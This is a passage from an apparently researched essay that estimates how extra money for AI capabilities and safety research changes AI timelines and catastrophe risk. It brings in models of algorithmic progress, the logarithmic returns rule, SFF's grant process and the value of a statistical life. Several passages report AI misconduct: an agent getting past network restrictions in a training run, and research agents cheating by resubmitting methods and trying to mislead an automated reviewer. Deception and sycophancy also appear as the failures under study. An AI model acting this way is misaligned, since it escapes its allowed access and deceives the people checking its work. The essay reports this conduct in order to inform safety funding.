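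MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates. For each of several levels of ability, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction per year in the compute needed, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60-fold.

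| Source | Improvement per year | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | Time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Combined score on 38 tests |
| Ho | 10× | 2–50× | Best guess for all training |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | Overall expectation for catch-up progress |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly others can reproduce an ability cheaply once a leading model has it. They can do this by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Distillation saves a lot of compute but, as Ho points out, it doesn't let a company reach a higher level of ability on the same budget. Transformative AI depends on progress at the frontier, so the higher catch-up figures are a poor guide to when it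 will arrive.

Even estimates that agree may not support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of about threefold improvement a year have different explanations, since two concern the efficiency of training and one concerns the cost of running a finished model.

Sparse data explains much of the remaining gap. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so some of the lines are fitted to only a few models. At one level of ability, MIRI's method gives a 30,000-fold improvement per year.

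Some of what these studies count as better software may be the effect of more compute. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations and found that two account for 91% of the efficiency gains at the largest scale they considered. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large models far more than small ones. In one comparison that Ho reproduces, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. A company that scaled up without inventing anything would therefore appear to be making rapid progress in software.

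Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and extrapolated the result by about five orders of magnitude to reach the largest scale. Better data also explains part of the progress. But if they are even half right, researchers alone can achieve less than past growth in efficiency suggests, and a grant for new algorithms may be worthwhile only if somebody else keeps funding larger training runs.

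### Whether researchers can replace compute

Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips matters most for a grant that pays only salaries. The grant works well if ten more researchers can do this by designing better experiments, but if every idea needs a large trial run, they will spend much of their time waiting for chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. If σ is above 1, research can keep growing with more labour alone, and if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits growth. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024.

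Two models give opposite answers about whether researchers can substitute for compute. In the first, the companies bought so much more compute per employee as it became cheaper that the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, which makes researchers and compute good substitutes. The second model counts experiments near the size of the company's largest training run. Those experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because the largest runs kept growing. This model's estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without more experiments.

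The data cannot settle which model is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute, although the two sources may define the categories differently. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second result. The first result is also fragile, because a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89.

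The effect on a salaries-only grant can be calculated from the production function that Whitfill and Wu use. Let K and L be compute and researchers relative to today's amounts, and suppose salaries are a third of research costs:

**Research effort = (⅔ × K^ρ + ⅓ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

| σ | Effort with twice the researchers | Effort with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.30 | 3.2 |
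| 1 | 1.26 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.4 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The value of σ makes little difference to how much a small grant achieves, unless σ is very close to zero. A company that divides its budget sensibly will already have moved money between salaries and chips until the last dollar spent on each adds about as much to progress. A small grant spent only on salaries or only on chips therefore adds nearly as much as one split between them.

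A university group with no large computers may have far too little compute. Paying for time on a cluster could make its existing students much more productive, while funding another doctoral student could add very little.

Abundant compute has the opposite problem if some research tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives an upper limit on research capacity when compute is unlimited. If machines can do a share α of the tasks and L people do the rest, capacity can never exceed

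**L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))**

where σ is below 1 and measures how well output on one task can replace output on another. With α at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, for example, the limit is 100 times what the people could do alone. It is proportional to L, so doubling the number of people would double it. In that situation a grant for salaries would be worth much more than one for chips, as long as it went to people who could do the tasks that machines could not.

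### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some of the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this feedback could make progress accelerate on its own, with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. This happens in their model if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research effort, λ/β, which they put at about 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability
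- the number of points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5

The second number would have to be at least 0.15, so each extra point of ability would need to make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's experience since February 2025. Its models gained 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point over the 16 points.

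Progress is not yet self-sustaining on these figures. The 9% estimate is probably too high because it relies on the engineers' own impressions. A METR survey of technical workers found a self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point. But the effect seems to be increasing, and an average over 16 points would obscure a recent jump. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Epoch AI reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

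The conclusion also depends on the rate of software progress, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, as Ho guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if much of the measured progress came from scaling up compute, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. Ho thinks both corrections are needed, and he now considers a runaway acceleration in software less likely than he did before, though still possible.

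Even weak feedback raises the value of an extra dollar. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency improves AI systems' research ability enough to add about another 0.6%. That 0.6% adds about 0.36%, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.5%. The long-run effect of a grant would then be about two and a half times what the simple research equation predicts.

The feedback from AI systems improving AI training may not last. If training consists of two processes with equal costs and AI systems can improve only one, making that one free only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress may accelerate on tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code, but be much slower on messier work. A donor who cares about when transformative AI arrives should therefore give less weight to gains on coding tests alone.

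### What $100 million a year would change

Suppose the world spends $500 billion a year on capabilities research, λ is 0.5, transformative AI is three years away, and a donor adds $100 million a year until then. All of these inputs are invented. The gift increases spending by 0.02%, which raises the rate of progress by 0.5 × 0.02% = 0.01%. Three years is about 26,300 hours, so transformative AI arrives about 2.6 hours sooner.

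This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The research equation gives a more complete result for a small, steady increase in effort:

**Time gained = (λ/β) × (ε/g) × (1 − e^(−βgt))**

Here ε is the proportional increase in effort (0.0002), g is the normal growth rate of efficiency (1.1 if it triples each year), and t is the number of years. If β is also 0.5, the gain is 1.3 hours. The gain could not exceed 1.6 hours however long the extra spending continued, provided total spending grew in proportion to it.

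Feedback from AI research partly offsets this because it effectively lowers β. If each 1% of efficiency brings another 0.6%, β falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the gain is 1.9 hours. The gain is the original 2.6 hours only if feedback exactly cancels the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and larger if feedback more than cancels it.

The donor pays $300 million in total, so r is about 15 to 32 seconds per million dollars. We still have to multiply r by the additional share.

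The estimate could be far too low for a neglected line of research. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on one approach, and it accounts for 1% of all progress (these figures are also invented). Another $100 million would raise the approach's output by 41% and total progress by 0.41%, bringing the date forward by four and a half days. But this assumes that the approach has been 50 times as productive per dollar as capabilities research in general. Such approaches may exist, since a few innovations seem to have produced most past gains in efficiency, but companies with billions to spend are also looking for them.

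Ideas that spread are another exception. The example treats $500 billion as one joint effort, but companies keep many results secret and repeat each other's work. If five companies spent $100 billion each and shared nothing, an extra $100 million a year at one of them would bring its own date forward by 13 hours. If it published everything it found with the money, the other four could gain about as much without paying for the research. The transformer spread this way after researchers at Google published it in 2017. A promising result can also attract investment worth many times the original grant, because investors finance most of what AI companies spend.

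### How slower growth in compute would delay AI

The effect of money is much easier to see when the whole industry's budget changes. Whitfill and colleagues modelled the effect of slower growth in compute. In their model, software improves only through experiments that use compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They then used OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028.

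On those projections, AI systems would not complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability until 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. If extra compute also brings diminishing gains in ability, as the underlying data weakly suggest, the delay for even week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

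The study assumes that researchers, human or artificial, never become the main source of progress. If AI systems could improve software quickly with the chips already available, the delays would be much shorter. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly, since halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The other weakness is the spending projection, which is more than a year old and comes from a single company.

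These delays don't imply that a small donor has much influence over the date. Compute has been growing so quickly that 0.02% more of it would put a company only about 1.2 hours ahead of the industry, assuming 4.5-fold growth a year. That is close to the estimate from the research equation, which is some evidence that the order of magnitude is right.

### Where money is not the limit

Chip factories take years to build. Until new ones open, a company that spends more on chips mostly outbids other buyers and adds little to world computing capacity. The extra spending brings transformative AI closer only if the company uses the chips better than the other buyers would have. In the research equation, R should therefore exclude the part of a budget increase that goes to higher chip prices. Computing capacity has still been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so supply does respond to demand over time.

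Power and land are harder to obtain with money alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over the last three years. Capital could also run short eventually, because spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy forever. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scenario for 2030 in which AI systems are useful assistants but still cannot robustly learn new skills, because of shortages of hardware, energy and data and weaknesses in current training methods.

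Companies also pause training for safety reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, after an agent got past the network restrictions in a training run, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI was not short of money on either occasion, and a research grant would not have ended either pause sooner.

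A pause can delay later milestones by much less than its own length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose compute keeps growing at a rate γ during a pause. If the laboratory pauses for δ years from time z, it loses e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz) units of research capacity, which it later makes up with its larger supply of compute. Suppose compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the laboratory stops for a month, three years before it would have reached transformative AI. By the end of those three years it has 36 times as much compute, so it can make up the lost month in about 21 hours, or about five days with crowding at λ = 0.5.

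Money spent on chips during a pause therefore need not be wasted if the laboratory can use the chips when it resumes work. The calculation assumes that chips keep arriving and that the laboratory can put all of them to work at once. If the pause also stopped data centre construction or drove investors away, the delay could be longer than the pause.

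## How safety research responds to more money

Safety research is a small field, so one grant can noticeably increase its total spending. The $100 million that added only 0.02% to the capabilities budget would add 5% to total safety spending of $2 billion. Nobody can observe the probability of catastrophe, so an estimate of r, measured in basis points per million dollars, has to start from an assumption about the shape of the returns curve or from judgements about particular projects.

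### The logarithmic rule

Each extra dollar spent on safety research tends to achieve less than the one before, partly because funders who choose well pay for the best projects first. Safety research also slows, as capabilities research does, when the field gets crowded and easy questions become scarce.

A simple rule with this property is that every doubling of total spending brings the same benefit. Let S be everything the field spends before transformative AI arrives, S₀ the amount at which its work starts to help, and d the cut in the probability of catastrophe from each doubling. Then

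**Total cut in risk = d × log₂(S/S₀)**

Since log₂ S equals ln S ÷ ln 2, and the slope of ln S is 1/S, one more dollar brings

**Marginal cut in risk = d ÷ (S × ln 2)**

Suppose S is $2 billion and d is 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points (both figures are invented). An additional million dollars then removes 20 ÷ (2,000 × 0.693), or 0.0144 basis points of risk. An additional $10 million of research removes about 0.14 basis points, which is roughly a 1 in 70,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If only half of a $10 million grant funded additional research, the grant would have half this effect.

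S includes money that the field has not spent yet. If it has spent $500 million so far and will spend another $1.5 billion, the right slope is the one at $2 billion, because the later money will arrive either way and the grant just makes the final total $10 million higher. Using the slope at $500 million would make the grant look four times as effective. The Anthropic fortunes therefore matter even to a donor who gives before they arrive. If they raised S to $10 billion, the same $10 million would remove only 0.03 basis points.

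If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar falls slowly as a large field grows. Adding $100 million to a $2 billion total lowers it by about 5%, which is too little for any grantmaker to detect. Logarithmic returns are therefore compatible with Coefficient Giving's impression that quality held up while its technical grants more than tripled.

The gap between average and marginal value can be wider than on the square-root curve, where the average is always twice the marginal value. If research starts to help at $20 million (also an invented figure), spending has doubled 6.6 times by $2 billion and removed 133 basis points, an average of 0.066 per million dollars. The next million removes less than a quarter of that average.

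### Problems of unknown difficulty

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns on problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, an open question about prime numbers.

The argument assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D, which is the amount of spending needed to solve it completely, and that spending less achieves nothing. If people don't know D even to within a factor of ten, they must spread their probabilities over a wide range. Cotton-Barratt suggests checking that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D. On a logarithmic scale, such a distribution will usually be a broad, smooth hump that is nearly flat in the middle. In that middle range, each doubling of spending has about the same chance of reaching the solution.

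If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

**ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)**

and the chance from one more dollar is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). Cotton-Barratt admits that no real distribution is exactly flat, but expects the approximation to be wrong by little more than a factor of two over the central range.

This gives a way to choose d. Suppose, using invented figures, that making advanced AI safe would cost between $100 million and $1 trillion, and that a solution would lower the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That range contains 13.3 doublings, so each doubling lowers the probability by 0.75 percentage points, and adding $10 million to a total of $2 billion lowers it by 0.54 basis points. The earlier figure of 0.2 percentage points per doubling therefore implies either a much harder problem or a solution that helps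 less.

The result is not very sensitive to the width of the range, because only its logarithm matters. A doubling has a 15% chance of success if the plausible difficulties span a factor of 100, 5% if they span a factor of a million, and 2.5% if they span a factor of a trillion. Two people with very different ideas of the hardest case could agree on d to within a factor of ten if they agree on what a solution would be worth.

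Past failure slightly raises the chance that each additional dollar solves the problem. If the field has spent $500 million without solving it, the solution must cost more than that, which rules out the range from $100 million to $500 million. The remaining probability is then spread over fewer doublings of spending, so the benefit of the $10 million rises from 0.54 to 0.66 basis points.

Cotton-Barratt also reaches a similar answer in a different way. Someone who knows nothing about a problem's scale should use a distribution with no preferred scale, which has to be a power law. After z dollars without success, it becomes a Pareto distribution, and the chance that the next dollar brings success is α/z, where α describes how quickly the probability of greater difficulties falls. Both formulas have past spending in the denominator, but α is hard to guess, whereas most people can at least attempt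 an upper bound on difficulty.

Safety research is a collection of problems, and partial progress may help. A second essay by Cotton-Barratt extends the logarithmic argument to whole research fields. If each problem in a field costs 10% more to solve than the last, and researchers solve the cheapest first, then once the field has solved many of them, each doubling of its total spending pays for about seven more solutions. The field's actual progress is then logarithmic in spending. For a single problem, the logarithm describes only what someone who doesn't know the problem's difficulty should expect.

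### Where the rule fails

Anyone who knows something about a problem's structure can improve on the rule. When Covid-19 appeared, going from $100 billion to $200 billion of spending could have given the world a noticeable chance of vaccinating itself, but going from $1 million to $2 million could not, because distributing billions of doses costs far more. In Cotton-Barratt's stylised example, a task has an unpredictable part and a routine part that costs 1,000 units, so the chance of success is zero below 1,000 units and may rise steeply just above that. In safety research, an experiment that only works on a very large model has this kind of threshold.

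Early money that falls short of a threshold can still be useful, because a cheap first result can persuade others to pay for the rest. The value of that money then depends on whether they do.

The top of the range may also include a known but slow solution. If that solution would certainly work for 100,000 units, the distribution has a spike there, and the last few dollars needed to reach the spike are worth far more than the rule implies.

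A new field may have increasing returns to funding at first. Its early members write the software, collect the data and train the students that later members rely on. Ten people who can check each other's work may achieve more than ten times what one person could alone. If so, progress follows an S-shaped curve as funding grows, and a logarithmic estimate fitted to the slow early stage will underestimate the value of the next dollar. AI safety as a whole has probably passed that stage, but a new approach with three researchers may not have.

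The most serious problem for short timelines is that there may be no solution in time. Money can't always speed up experiments that each depend on the last, and some problems may have no solution. Suppose, in the trillion-dollar example, there is an initial 30% chance that no amount of spending would work. After $500 million without success, that chance rises to 34%, because failure is more likely if the problem is impossible. The benefit of the next $10 million falls from 0.66 to 0.43 basis points. If the problem is solvable, past failure suggests that the solution is slightly nearer, but it also makes it less likely that the problem is solvable.

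The rule also suits discoveries better than routine work. Researchers need to discover a method only once, but they have to test every new model. The cost of testing twenty models with an established procedure is fairly predictable, and returns should be closer to linear than logarithmic until the evaluators run short of staff.

### Counting research years

The other approach is to estimate what particular projects produce and add up the results. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does safety research and trains new researchers, published detailed models of this kind for programmes meant to draw students and professionals into the field. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the method shows how much such estimates depend on a few judgements.

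The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work today by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The models weight a professor's time at ten times a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's at a tenth. They multiply hours by these weights and by ability, relevance, productivity, the chance of staying in AI and a discount for later work, then add up the results over a career. A programme's benefit is the difference between the totals with and without it.

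| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden behaviour in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One strong scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
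| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One strong doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

One scientist can produce 84 research years in a single year because the models assume the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as the benchmark. Multiplying these two factors gives 100, and small adjustments for productivity and timing reduce that to 84.

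The social event ranks highest because it cost about $15 a person. With roughly 300 people expected, the estimate implies that the party led each guest to produce about half a quality-adjusted research year that they otherwise would not have, which is hard to believe. The models use only a very slight shift in what guests work on, but they apply it over many years and give professors a weight of ten. Any error in the assumed shift directly affects the result, and the Center for AI Safety found that choosing between two plausible views of relevance could change the estimated impact by more than a factor of 1,000.

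Comparisons between students and established researchers depend heavily on the discount rate. The models discount research by 20% a year, on the grounds that subfields grow exponentially and early entrants influence their direction. At that rate, a research year today is worth about six research years in eight years' time, when a third-year undergraduate might finish a doctorate. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because better AI models would be available to study, a research year today would be worth 0.23 of a research year then.

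Research years must also be converted into basis points removed before they can go into the formula for r. If a million dollars of ordinary salary grants produces 170 research years and removes 0.0144 basis points, each research year removes 0.000085 basis points. At that rate, a million dollars of conference parties would remove 2.5 basis points, but no one could spend that much on them because the number of interested people at one conference limits what a party can do. The models account for this limit by using a separate curve for each programme, largely based on guesses, with the social scaling much less well than the workshop.

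### Drawing a curve for each applicant

Some funders ask evaluators to draw the marginal value curve directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a 2025 round for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with twelve evaluators in one general and two specialised tracks. For each application, an evaluator specified how valuable another dollar would be at every level of funding, and revised the curve after discussions with the others.

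An algorithm then turns the curves into grants by simulating a series of turns. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the evaluators take turns allocating money, and each turn's money goes where that evaluator's curves show the highest marginal value. In an earlier round that gave away $9.6 million, each turn allocated $1,000, and three numbers defined each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. The funder also draws a curve for each evaluator, which determines how much money that person directs.

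In this invented example, one evaluator divides money between a laboratory and a training programme. The laboratory's first dollar has a value of 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. The programme's first dollar has a value of 6, and the value falls in the same way to zero at $600,000. The evaluator gives everything to the laboratory until its marginal value drops to 6, then splits the rest so that the next dollar is worth the same at both. With $300,000, the laboratory gets $200,000 and the programme gets $100,000, and the next dollar is worth 5. With $440,000, they get $240,000 and $200,000, and the next dollar is worth 4. Repeating this for every budget gives the marginal returns for the whole list of applicants.

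Evaluators in the 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, although the fund had expected $10–20 million. They don't have to agree on which applicants to support. MIRI, for example, received a recommendation of about $1.61 million, of which the three evaluators in one specialised track supplied $1.56 million. This process suits research on problems of unknown difficulty, where a majority might reject an approach that later works. But an applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, who may be mistaken. Low support from the other evaluators doesn't necessarily mean they thought poorly of an applicant, because additional funding is less valuable once somebody has funded it.

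Applicants can game the curves. In the earlier version, where value declined in a straight line by default, an applicant who could justify spending $400,000 instead of $200,000 would receive twice as much before the marginal value of funding it halved. One evaluator from that round found more money than good places to put it, and thought that any of the evaluators, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part. Their combined lists absorbed almost all of it, which is better evidence of the variety of their opinions than of how quickly returns were diminishing.

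This procedure measures marginal value directly, but in units set by one evaluator's judgment. It can therefore rank grants but can't show how many basis points any of them removes. A donor could convert the evaluator's values to basis points by estimating r for one well-understood grant and scaling the rest. I would trust the ranking more than the absolute figures.

Other funders may soon provide more data. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in its 2026 rounds. Lightcone Commons, a new programme with initial funding from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others, uses the same process and aims to run four rounds a year, according to *ai safety funder bulletin*.

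### Automated safety researchers

These methods mostly assume that people do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of one kind of safety research AI systems can do without people. The work comes from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of California, Berkeley.

The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey that other agents had written. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety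 benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results.

A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

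The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten failures in a benchmark the agents did not know about. Methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no detectable difference. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

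The comparison favored the agents because they could try a method, see its score and adjust it, while the people submitted one idea and could not revise it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it because some attempts score well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not claim the comparison is direct. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability checks scored above zero, so a second attempt might have helped the people a lot.

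Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the early version's score to 65% using only about 2,400 examples. The version that Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72%. But the early version had already received some relevant training, and the score covers only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

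### Whether compute can replace people

At $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, so a million dollars would pay for about a thousand runs, or somewhat fewer after paying for chips. The field probably has far fewer than a thousand well-measured failures to work on, and each run stops improving after a while. This type of research is short of people who notice new failures and build reliable benchmarks for them, while money and people who invent methods are unlikely to be scarce for long. The agents needed several benchmarks per failure, because methods tuned on only one did not generalise.

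Compute would become a bigger constraint if the failures took longer to appear. An agent that can test a method in half an hour gets 48 times as many attempts as one whose tests each take a day. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may show up only during days of autonomous work, and that safety could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A grant for computing time would then be worth much more than it is for short benchmark runs.

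Much of safety research has no score to optimize. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many of its important tasks are vague and hard to supervise. They warn that automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI systems miss, leaving developers confident in a system that is not safe. Their warning does not depend on an AI system deliberately sabotaging the research or on nobody finding a solution.

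The marginal value of automated research can therefore be negative. For example, a project might remove one basis point of risk if it is sound, but have a 5% chance of containing an unnoticed error that leads a company to release a system adding 30 basis points. On average, the project would raise risk by about half a basis point. Funding people who can find such errors would then be worth more than funding more agents.

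Cheating was rare in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, occurring in 39 of 1,601 detected attempts, but it shows why somebody has to check the agents' work. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

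Cheaper research also raises the value of an extra dollar by less than one might expect. If every dollar buys ten times as much research, the logarithm of the total rises by a constant, but its slope with respect to spending stays at 1/S, so the field achieves more while the next dollar reduces risk by the same amount as before. The value of an extra dollar does rise if automation makes only future research cheaper. Suppose the field has already spent $1 billion, will spend another $1 billion, and each future dollar buys four times as much research as a past one. The marginal dollar is then worth 1.6 times what it would be without automation. Even unlimited productivity would only double its value, because past research would become negligible but future dollars would still have diminishing returns. The logarithmic rule could be wrong about such a large change, particularly if the extra research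 got the field past a threshold.

### Safety work that advances capabilities

Some people object that safety research brings dangerous systems closer because it can also improve products. Several of the failures in Chen and colleagues' experiment, such as inventing facts or obeying instructions hidden in a web page, would also put off customers. Some safety research may even require new abilities, since a system that learns what people value needs a good model of human psychology.

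The damage from earlier arrival alone is probably small for a typical grant. On the previous section's invented figures, capabilities research brings transformative AI forward by at most about 32 seconds per million dollars. If all of a $10 million safety grant also counted as ordinary capabilities research, transformative AI would arrive about five minutes earlier. This would cancel the 0.14 basis points of risk that the grant removes only if losing a day of preparation added nearly 40 basis points, which is implausible.

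A safety method that the whole industry adopts could speed up AI more. If the research behind it were 100 times as effective at speeding up AI as ordinary capabilities research, the grant would bring the date forward by about nine hours. It would then do net harm if losing a year of preparation added more than about 1.4 percentage points of risk, and many people who worry about AI believe that losing a year would add more than that.

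Another version of the objection is that safety research can lead a company to release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. A company bears only part of the cost of a catastrophe, so it may accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else. Suppose it will release a system if the probability of catastrophe is below 5%. Without further research the probability is 6%, and the company waits. Research lowers it to 4%, so the company releases the system. Although the system is safer than before, the world now faces a 4% risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

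The usual reply is that somebody would have released the system anyway. In this example, the research is beneficial if the chance of such a release is greater than two thirds, since the world would then have faced more than a 4% risk without the research. The reply is persuasive when several companies are at a similar stage and one of them is reckless. It is weaker when a single cautious company is well ahead, or when governments would enforce a delay.

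The value of more funding also depends on how AI systems fail. If harm shrinks gradually as safety methods improve, almost any progress helps. If systems seem safe until they reach some level of ability and then fail completely, research that fixes only visible faults may encourage companies to build the next system but may not make that system any safer.

Donors can partly avoid the problem by choosing what to fund. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their models from insulting customers, so most of that work would happen, and speed up deployment, without a grant. Theoretical research, methods for detecting deception and independent tests of dangerous abilities offer less immediate profit and are more likely to depend on outside money. Such work can still speed up deployment. For example, a theoretical result could make a very capable system reliable enough to sell.

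A research programme is probably not easier to stop than to start once it has employees, an established method and customers, and once most of the people qualified to judge it work on it. This weakens the argument some make for funding the research even when its overall effect is uncertain, on the grounds that it can easily be stopped later.

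## What lower risk and earlier AI are worth

The last term in the formula is v, the value of removing one basis point of risk or of bringing transformative AI forward by a day. If a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about 8 billion people, removing one basis point of risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation. A government also needs a figure in dollars to compare safety research with roads or hospitals.

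### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers can estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by observing how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

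Charles Jones, the economist behind the research equation, calculates in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025) that, at $10 million per life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If AI poses this risk once in the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending 5–10% of income every year.

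Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI poses at least that much risk over the next decade. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody had worked out whether 4% was the right amount. Another difference is that people knew staying at home would slow the virus, while nobody knows how much a given sum will reduce the risk from AI.

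The $100,000 figure also extrapolates to a 1% risk from the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from risks of around one in 10,000, a hundred times smaller. People cannot pay a hundred times as much if that exceeds their income, so they would probably give up less than $100,000.

### Jones's model

In the model, people decide what share of their income to spend on safety over a period of several years. At the end of the period a single danger either kills everyone or passes for good. The probability of extinction is

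**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)**

Here x is the share of GDP spent on safety, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that fraction. In the baseline, the period is ten years, the initial risk is 1%, and spending can remove half of it. Spending one year of GDP, about $28 trillion for the United States, would remove half of that removable part and lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The effectiveness figures are assumptions, and Jones varies them widely.

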